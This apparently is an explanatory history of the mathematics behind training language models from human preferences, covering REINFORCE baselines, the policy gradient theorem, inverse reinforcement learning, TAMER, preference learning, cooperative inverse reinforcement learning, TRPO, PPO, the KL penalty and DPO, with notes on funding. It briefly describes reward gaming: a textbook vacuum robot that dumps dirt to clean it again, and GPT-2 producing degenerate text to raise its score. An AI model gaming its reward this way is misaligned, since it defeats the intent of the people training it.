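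Williams's formula allows for a baseline *b*, a number that the learner subtracts from the reward before making the update. The baseline can depend on the situation but not on the action chosen. Its average effect on the gradient is

Σ π(a) b ∇ln π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel, and the estimate stays unbiased whatever the baseline.

An example with two actions shows what the baseline is for. Suppose action A always earns 10 and action B always earns 8. The policy has one parameter *w* and picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The gradient of ln π is then 1 − p if the learner picks A and −p if it picks B. When *w* is zero, each action has a probability of 50%, and the estimates are as follows.

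| Baseline | Estimate after A | Estimate after B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 8 × (−0.5) = −4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 × (−0.5) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | −10 × 0.5 = −5 | −12 × (−0.5) = 6 | 0.5 |

All three averages equal the true gradient, but without a baseline each estimate misses it by 4.5. If the learner multiplies the estimate by 0.1 and adds it to *w*, picking A raises the probability of A to 62%, while picking B lowers it to 40%. B earns a positive reward, so the learner reinforces it even though A is better. Most of each reward is common to both actions, and this shared part pushes *w* up or down depending on which action the learner picked. A baseline of 9 removes it, so either action raises the probability of A to about 51%, a smaller step but always in the right direction. A baseline of 20 makes the estimates noisier than using no baseline, so only a suitable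 baseline lowers the variance.

Williams noted that without a baseline, a learner whose rewards are always positive behaves like a biased random walk and may end up permanently choosing the worse action. His proof gave no reason to prefer one baseline over another, but extensive experiments convinced him that one based on recent rewards could make learning much faster. The average reward is a common choice, but it doesn't always minimize variance. For example, if action A gives a reward of 10 and action B gives 8, a policy that picks A 90% of the time has an average reward of 9.8, but a baseline of 8.2 would remove all the noise from its updates. Peter Dayan had tested the minimum-variance baseline in simulations and found only a slight improvement over the average.

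For tasks with many steps and one reward at the end, Williams added up ∇ln π over the steps and multiplied the sum by the final reward minus the baseline. This gives every step an equal share of the credit or blame, and he reported that learning was especially slow. He also found that the reward often needed careful design, because some obvious choices led the learner to settle on poor solutions. An NSF grant supported his paper.

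### The policy gradient theorem

In a task with many steps, changing the policy also changes which states the learner reaches. It might seem that the gradient must include this effect, which would be hard to estimate without knowing the transition probabilities. In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave a short proof that it need not. Let V(s) and Q(s, a) now be the values under the current policy instead of the best one. The value of a state is the average of Q over the policy's choices, so by the product rule

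∇V(s) = Σ [ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s) + π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a) ]

with the sum over actions. Q(s, a) consists of an immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The rewards and transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so ∇Q(s, a) is γ times the average of ∇V(s′) over the possible next states. The gradient at one state is therefore a local term, Σ Q(s, a)∇π(a | s), plus the discounted gradient at the next state. Substituting the same expression for the next state, then for the one after it, and so on, leaves only local terms:

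∇J = Σ d(s) Σ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

J is now the value of the starting state, the outer sum runs over states, and d(s) counts how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. The gradient of d(s) does not appear, so a learner can estimate the expression by following its policy and recording what happens.

Sutton and his co-authors also proved that a critic's learned estimate can replace Q without biasing the gradient, provided that its form matches the form of the policy and the learner has fitted it well. They used this result to prove that a version of the method reaches a locally optimal policy, which no small change would improve, although a very different policy might be better. As with REINFORCE, subtracting any function of the state from Q leaves the gradient unchanged. They recommended subtracting an estimate of V(s). This gives an estimate of the advantage, Q(s,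 a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

All four authors worked at AT&T Labs, and they named no grant in their acknowledgements. At the same conference, Konda and Tsitsiklis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented similar results in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They too found that the critic does not need to learn the full value function, only the part that affects the actor's gradient. NSF and the Air Force supported their research, which they described as simultaneous with and independent of the AT&T work. Both groups built on earlier versions of the formula, including one Tsitsiklis published with Peter Marbach in 1998.

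Michael Littman, an NSF division director, said in NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* that many AI breakthroughs "wouldn't be possible" without Barto's research. That is hard to defend strictly for the policy gradient theorem, since a company laboratory and a publicly funded university group reached much the same result in the same year. It is more plausible for reinforcement learning as a whole, because both groups relied on temporal-difference learning and the actor-critic design, which the Massachusetts project had developed when few others were interested.

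### What language model training inherited

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a word or piece of a word. A complete answer usually earns one score at the end, as in Williams's many-step version of REINFORCE. Training uses policy gradients, and the later trust-region and proximal methods limit how far each update can move the policy. Baselines are also standard. Some developers train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of an unfinished answer, while others compare each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt. These methods descend from the earlier work in the strongest sense, because they reuse its formulas. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with policy gradients in 2017, 25 years after Williams's paper and 31 years after the technical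 report that first presented some of its results.

Reinforcement learning for language models makes almost no use of tables of values, because a model would hardly ever see the same state twice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^47 possible texts only ten pieces long. Language models also depend much less on unaided exploration than the pole-balancing system, which began with no skill and had to discover useful pushes by trying them. A language model that chose words at random would almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding, but pretraining has already made sensible sentences likely. Reinforcement learning then has to find the better answers among those the model can already produce, although it can also build longer strategies from them.

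## 1998 to 2016: Learning what people want from their behaviour and feedback

Policy gradients and temporal-difference learning can train a system to earn more reward, but somebody first has to define the reward. This was easy for pole balancing, where the pole either falls or stays up, but most everyday tasks combine several aims. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, where a driver keeps a safe distance from other cars, stays away from the curb and pedestrians, maintains a reasonable speed and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function needs a weight for each aim, setting exactly how much of one to give up for another. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently write down the weights. In practice, engineers adjusted a reward by hand until the system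 behaved as they wanted. Abbeel and Ng considered this a significant barrier to the wider use of reinforcement learning.

A reward can also look sensible and still produce behaviour that nobody wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

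### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, proposed inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one use he had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour. The survey also says that inferring a reward can be better than copying the behaviour directly, because even a slight change in the surroundings can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies. Control engineers called the problem inverse optimal control, and *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, credits Rudolf Kalman with posing it first.

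Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards could explain a given policy. Let *a₁* stand for whatever action the expert takes in each state, P_a₁ for the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that action, and P_a for the same table under some other action. R lists the reward of every state, and I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action,

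(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is V, the list of state values under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

If the reward is zero everywhere, every value is zero and the condition holds whatever the expert does. Many less trivial rewards also satisfy it. Suppose a person standing between two rooms always enters the left one and stays there. The condition requires only that the left room's reward be at least as high as the right room's, so the rewards could be 1 and 0, 0 and −100, or 0 and 0. The person may like the left room, dread the right one or have no preference, and watching for longer would not show which is true.

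Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by preferring rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best one by a wide margin. They also limited the size of the rewards and added a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can then find the answer efficiently. However, these rules are conveniences that would poorly fit someone with many mild preferences, and the observed behaviour would not reveal the poor fit.

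### Matching the expert's results

Abbeel and Ng avoided having to find the true reward. They described each state by a list of features φ(s), such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(s). Let μ be the list of each feature's average discounted total under a policy, so that the policy's value is w·μ. Two policies with the same μ have the same value whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the expert's μ does as well as the expert without knowing what the expert wants.

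Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It adds this policy to the ones it has found and repeats these steps until no choice of weights gives the expert more than a tiny advantage. Abbeel and Ng proved that this happens after a limited number of rounds. Some mixture of the policies, with one picked at random at the start of each run, then performs almost as well as the expert.

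A demonstrator drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned to imitate every one. In the "nice" style, the learned driver avoided collisions. In the "nasty" style, the demonstrator hit as many cars as possible and spent about 12% of the time in collisions, compared with 13% for the learned driver. The algorithm gave collisions a negative weight in the nice style and a positive weight in the nasty style. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to measure the imitations against, so they judged them by eye and picked each policy by inspection from those the algorithm produced.

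### The maximum-entropy model

Feature matching leaves an ambiguity of its own. When a demonstrator is less than perfect, many different mixtures of policies produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this by choosing the probabilities that match the totals and are otherwise as even as possible. If actions have predictable results, the probability of a path ζ through the states is

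P(ζ) = e^(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here f(ζ) lists the path's feature totals and θ lists their weights, so θ·f(ζ) is the path's total reward. Z(θ) is the sum of e^(θ·f) over all possible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The model allows for mistakes because it treats worse paths as less probable, not impossible. It also deals with the zero reward, which now predicts that every path is equally likely and so fits badly if people consistently favour some routes. To find the weights, the program compares the demonstrators' feature totals with those the model predicts. If drivers use more interstate than predicted, the program raises the weight on interstates, and it stops when the totals agree.

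When there are only two possible paths, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Ziebart and colleagues instead derived the formula from a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes published in 1957, and they cited neither Bradley and Terry nor Luce, so the shared form is not evidence that they borrowed it.

They tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Given only the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance. The overlap was 75.3% for an earlier method of inverse reinforcement learning and 72.4% for simply assuming that drivers take the fastest route. The improvement was statistically significant, but most of the accuracy came from knowing the road map and that drivers want to save time. A later version, maximum causal entropy, works better for actions whose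 results depend on chance. By 2022 it had become the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning, according to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### TAMER: approval and disapproval

Inverse reinforcement learning usually needs someone who can perform the task well, but TAMER, the system in Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), needs only someone who can judge the agent's performance. The person watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns a function H(s, a) that predicts the person's response to action *a* in state *s*. After each key press, it adjusts H to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual responses. It then takes the action with the highest predicted response. If the person presses nothing, H stays the same,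 because the person may have stopped paying attention.

TAMER treats each key press as a judgement of what the agent has just done, and does not add up future rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already takes an action's long-term effects into account. Such immediate feedback removes most of the difficulty of working out which of many earlier actions deserves the credit. Some difficulty remains in fast tasks because people need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so in those tasks the program spreads each response over several recent actions.

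Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, a computer game in which the player clears lines by fitting falling blocks together. At least a quarter of them could not program. After two practice runs, they trained agents that cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. The other methods that Knox and Stone compared had learned almost nothing by then, but some reached far higher peaks:

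| Method | Lines per game at its peak | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 3 |
| Policy iteration | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The genetic algorithm's peak was almost 9,000 times TAMER's. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. In a second task, 19 people trained a simulated car to reach the top of a steep hill by rocking back and forth to gain momentum. Their agents did better at first, but a well-tuned program that learned without human help performed about as well after five attempts. Human approval therefore helped these agents mainly at the start of learning.

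Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so that the same move earns less approval than before. A similar shift in how people rated things had led food researchers to prefer comparisons.

### Learning from comparisons

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, working in France, turned to comparisons because of a problem in swarm robotics. The designer of a swarm knows how the whole group should behave, but not what reward each robot should receive, and cannot show a robot what to do. The designer can still watch two attempts and say which is better. Their first algorithm, from 2011, repeats three steps:

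1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert compares the demonstration with the best one so far.
3. The robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and uses it to choose the next policy.

In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the program sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and represents each demonstration by a list *u* of the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. It scores the demonstration as w·u, where *w* is a list of weights. The program looks for the smallest weights that make each preferred demonstration outscore its rival by at least 1, with a penalty for every comparison that falls short. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this does not give the probability that the expert will prefer one demonstration to another.

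The 2011 algorithm chose the next policy by its estimated score plus a bonus for being different from earlier demonstrations. APRIL, the 2012 algorithm, instead uses the approximate expected score of whichever demonstration the expert will prefer, the new one or the current best. After a few comparisons, many sets of weights still fit the expert's answers. Some score the new demonstration above the current best, and others score it below. APRIL takes the new demonstration's score under the first group and the current best's score under the second, and combines them according to how probable each group is. A risky policy can therefore be worth showing, because if the expert dislikes it, the robot can return to the old one.

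Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on a version of the car-and-hill task and on choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient over 12 months. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which started with a complete expert demonstration and found the best policy in two rounds on the cancer problem and about seven on the car problem. APRIL matched it on both problems after 15 comparisons, each of which gave only a better-or-worse answer. The "expert" was a program that followed a fixed rule, such as preferring the patient with the lower sum of tumour size and drug toxicity. The tests therefore show that a few consistent answers can be enough, but they don't show whether people would answer consistently.

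In 2011, Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues also published a method that compares actions instead of whole demonstrations. In a given state, the program tries each possible action, then follows its current policy to the end. It ranks the actions by their outcomes and learns to predict the ranking in other states. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that a human expert would find such comparisons demanding, because the expert would need to know the long-term outcome of each action.

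Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli had an expert compare trajectories, which are records of what an agent did from start to finish. Their program keeps a probability for every policy the expert might have in mind. It draws two policies according to these probabilities and runs both from the same starting state, and the expert picks the better trajectory. The program uses Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of policies that fit the answer. The fit depends on the geometric distance between trajectories, and Abdelkareem and colleagues point out that the method therefore works well only when a few numbers are enough to describe a state. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips instead and replaced Akrour's weighted sum with a neural network.

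### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In 2016 Russell returned to the subject with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, this time with AI safety as an explicit motive. Their paper opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine they cannot easily interfere with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this the value alignment problem and argued that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not solve it.

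A robot that observes someone's morning routine may correctly infer that the person wants coffee, but it should not then try to get coffee for itself. This flaw is easy to fix by giving the robot the goal of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. A harder flaw to fix is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as efficiently as they can, as if no robot were watching. But quickly making a cup of coffee is a poor way to teach somebody else to make one. A good teacher would explain the steps, point out where the spare coffee is and let the learner try.

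Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning therefore treats the problem as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both can earn more reward if they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best possible pair of policies needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ, which makes the game much easier to solve than cooperative games with hidden information in general.

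Their example is a human who wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips, and the robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely. If the human ignored the robot, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 at first to gain 3.2 later, so a robot that assumes people always act efficiently would be wrong about this human.

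A follow-up, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), tested the idea with people. Participants worked with a robot to choose ingredients for a recipe, and succeeded more often with a cooperative robot than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Many said they had behaved similarly with both, which suggests that people teach without being asked to and that only the cooperative robot used this teaching.

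The theory still assumes that the human knows θ, which is a strong assumption about someone who could not write down a reward for driving. The two players must also coordinate perfectly beforehand to use its best pair of policies. RLHF does not use this game, and its comparisons of outputs are closer to Akrour's work than to Russell's.

### What the funders wanted

Abbeel and Ng worked under a contract with the US Department of the Interior and DARPA, the US military's research agency. The contract's purpose is unconfirmed. Their paper addressed the practical difficulty engineers had in writing rewards for robots and vehicles.

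An NSF Graduate Research Fellowship and DARPA's Bootstrap Learning programme supported TAMER. The fellowship pays for a student's training, so NSF need not have had a particular problem in mind. DARPA probably wanted machines that people could teach without programming them, since Knox and Stone give this as one of their aims, but this is unconfirmed. Their other aim was to reduce the number of harmful mistakes a machine makes while learning, such as crashes by a self-driving car.

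Symbrion, a European Union project, funded Akrour's work, and the French national research agency paid for part of the 2012 work through a Franco-Japanese project called Sydinmalas. Akrour and colleagues say they wanted to control robot swarms when nobody could write a reward for a single robot, which fits Symbrion's interest in the work. The French agency's aim in funding Sydinmalas is unconfirmed.

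Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper lists no funder. No funder has been confirmed for Russell's 1998 paper, Ng and Russell's algorithms, the methods developed by Cheng and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Russell worked at the University of California, Berkeley, a state university, so public money probably paid at least part of his salary.

None of the confirmed support in this period was for AI safety. The public money that can be traced mostly went to applied work on robots and teachable machines, but the problems were much closer to alignment than food tasting was. Akrour's operators could recognise good behaviour but not define it, and people later had the same difficulty with helpfulness in language models. This similarity may be one reason why Christiano and colleagues' work on human comparisons appeared only six years after Akrour's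 first algorithm, compared with 65 years after the Bradley–Terry formula.

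## 2017 to 2026: Training language models on human preferences

Akrour's robots learned from a person's comparisons, but only in small tasks, and with a score that added up weighted features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, working at OpenAI and at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, extended the approach to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. The main obstacle was the cost of paying people to judge the behaviour, because a neural network could need thousands of hours of experience to learn a video game.

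### Learning a reward from short clips

Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of what the agent did, and trained a reward model to supply the other judgements. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The program took pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sent them to a person. The person picked the better clip, marked the two as equal or declined to compare them.
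3. The program adjusted the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model assigns a reward to every step in a clip. The Bradley–Terry formula, with each clip's total reward as its score, then gives the probability P₁ that a person picks clip 1. Training minimises the loss

−Σ (μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂)

where the sum runs over all comparisons and P₂ is 1 − P₁. If the person picked clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. Suppose clip 1's total is one point higher, so that P₁ is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2, so a surprising answer changes the reward model more. Apart from the ties, minimising this loss is the maximum-likelihood method that Bradley and Terry used for taste tests.

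Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula because people occasionally press the wrong button, however obvious the answer is. They assumed that 10% of answers were random. This raised the predicted chance of someone picking a clip that is five points worse from 0.7% to 5.6%, so one mistake distorted the rewards less. They also trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their normalised outputs. They asked people to compare the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

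In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers nearly matched agents that learned from the true reward. Results varied more on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the standard algorithm because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, while the game's own reward was hard to find by chance. These comparisons are rough, since each result with human feedback came from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback in two of the robotics tasks.

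The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. The training used 900 human answers, which took less than an hour to give. A typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so human judgement no longer made up most of the cost by a wide margin.

### What the 2017 method borrowed

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their loss "follows the Bradley-Terry model", that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's, and that their way of asking for feedback "closely follows" Wilson's. They described their key contribution as scaling "human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning", meaning reinforcement learning with large neural networks.

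That contribution required changes to the earlier designs. Akrour's experts compared whole demonstrations, while Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared short clips, taking three to five seconds per comparison. The new experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but less than ten times as much human time. Wilson had tested his method only on simulated answers and assumed that the program could restart the task from any state. Christiano and colleagues used real people and clips that began in different states.

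"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) has weaker links to inverse reinforcement learning. It cites Ng and Russell's work as an alternative that does not suit behaviour people cannot demonstrate. It also notes that its method could be seen as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences. Neither passage identifies anything the method took from this earlier work, so both links are resemblances rather than documented influences.

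Christiano and colleagues thanked OpenAI and DeepMind for their support and named no grant, but the algorithm that trained their simulated robots was developed with military funding at a university.

### Trust-region and proximal policy optimization

A policy gradient indicates which way to change a policy, but not how far. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked on this problem at the University of California, Berkeley. To judge a possible new policy, the learner reuses actions that the old policy took. It multiplies the advantage A of each action by the ratio

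k = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

so an action that the new policy would take twice as often counts double. This estimate ignores the fact that the new policy would also reach different states, and it becomes less reliable as the two policies move apart.

The researchers measured the distance between policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*, this is the average of ln(p/q) over outcomes drawn from *p*. It is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. They proved that

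true gain ≥ estimated gain − C × D

where D is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state, and C is 4εγ/(1 − γ)². Here γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest advantage, ignoring its sign. An update that makes the right-hand side positive is certain to improve the policy. But if γ is 0.99, C is almost 40,000 times ε, and a learner that obeyed the formula would take minute steps. Trust-region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore drops the penalty and sets a fixed limit on the average divergence in each update. This gives up the strict guarantee, although in the researchers' tests the policy still tended to improve steadily with little tuning.

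TRPO was complicated to program. John Schulman, its lead author, later developed a simpler method at OpenAI, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, presented. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximises the average of

min( kA, clip(k, 0.8, 1.2) A )

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose a language model gives a word a 10% probability and the word turns out better than expected. Raising its probability to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the word turns out worse than expected, the benefit of lowering its probability stops at 8%. When an update moves a probability in the wrong direction, taking the minimum leaves the full penalty in place, so later updates can still correct the mistake. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*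 (2026) describes clipping as an approximation of TRPO's limit that avoids its heavy computation.

The OpenAI researchers compared versions of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, the best version with a penalty on divergence averaged 0.74, and a version with no limit averaged −0.39.

The US Office of Naval Research, DARPA and the Army Research Office funded trust region policy optimization (TRPO). The paper on proximal policy optimization (PPO) names no outside funder, but public money still contributed to PPO, because PPO simplified TRPO and one of its researchers had worked on TRPO. Christiano and colleagues used TRPO for alignment only two years after its publication.

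### From video games to text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million weights. People read the beginning of a passage and picked the best of four continuations. The reward model gave each continuation a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a person would pick that continuation was e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four, which is Luce's formula for choices among several options. The researchers then trained GPT-2 with PPO to write continuations that scored highly.

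The researchers had first asked workers for ratings from 1 to 10, and met the same problems as the food scientists of the 1950s. Two good workers often used the scale differently, and their ratings shifted during training as they got used to the improving text.

Starting from a pretrained model created a new risk. GPT-2 could already write fluent English, and training it only to raise its score could destroy that ability. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

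R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. On average, the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the starting model. PPO's clipping limits each update but not the total effect of thousands of updates. Without the penalty, a model trained to write positive text produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

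Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Natasha Jaques and her co-authors, who had used it in *Sequence Tutor* (2016) to fine-tune models that generate sequences. The paper traces the penalty to KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues rewards while staying close to an existing policy, and cites 2007 work by Emanuel Todorov. The penalty reached language models trained on human preferences 12 years after Todorov's work. The funding for this work is unconfirmed.

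GPT-2 learned to write in a requested style from 5,000 human choices. People preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when they wanted positive text and 86% of the time when they wanted vivid description. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues focused on summaries of Reddit posts. They went back to having people compare two texts at a time and collected the comparisons in batches. Ziegler and colleagues had tried to collect them continuously during training, which made it hard to catch careless workers in time.

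OpenAI extended the method from single tasks to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It trained versions of GPT-3 on human data and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labelers judged InstructGPT's answers more appropriate than those of GPT-3 models of the same design without this training, and found that it followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) reports that the training used about 10,000 examples of good answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022, it reported using the same methods with slight differences in data collection.

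### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires training a reward model, generating answers throughout the reinforcement learning stage and keeping the process stable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, starts from the same penalised objective. For one prompt, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

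J = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over every possible answer. Now define another policy,

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β ln Z

Substituting this into J gives

J = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π*(y) )

Z does not depend on π, and the sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative. J is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, so π* is the best policy.

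Computing Z would mean adding up every possible answer, which is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt. It cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = β ln( π*(A) / π₀(A) ) − β ln( π*(B) / π₀(B) )

The derivation depends on the fact that adding the same number to every score changes nothing, which looked like a weakness in the taste tests. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy being trained in place of π* and call the right-hand side *g*. If people preferred A, the loss is −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) ). This loss uses the language model's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores.

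For example, suppose a policy can give only two answers. It picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and *w* starts at zero, so both answers begin at 50%. Here *g* is βw. If β is 0.5, the learning rate is 1 and a person prefers A, the update adds β/(1 + e^g) to *w*, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of A rises to 56%. A second update on the same preference adds 0.23 and raises the probability to 62%. The updates shrink as the policy gives the preferred answer more probability, and they are largest when it favors the other answer.

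If people prefer A only 75% of the time, the updates balance when *g* is ln 3, or 1.10. Then *w* is 2.20 and the policy picks A 90% of the time. If everybody prefers A, no finite *w* balances the updates, and the probability of A keeps rising towards 100% whatever the value of β. Bradley and Terry's ratings have the same problem when one sample wins every tasting. Preference datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, so the penalty may restrain DPO less than the formula suggests. How far the policy moves then depends partly on the other examples and on when training stops.

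Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to six billion weights. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. According to Lambert, DPO had little effect on released models until late 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. It then became popular because it was cheap and simple. But Lambert reports that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out" in leading models, for reasons researchers do not fully understand.

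The Office of Naval Research helped pay for direct preference optimization (DPO), as did seed grants from Stanford University, a private institution. By then, companies had been leading this line of research for six years, so public funding supported its later development as well as its distant origins.

### How developers train models in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of feedback. Developers can also write down the qualities they want and have a language model compare pairs of answers against that text. Rafailov and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 work as an example, in which people supplied written principles for harmlessness instead of labelling each answer. Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude is a present-day document of this kind. Developers can use the model's judgements to train a reward model or use them directly in DPO, and the formula can stay the same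 whether people or a model made the judgements.

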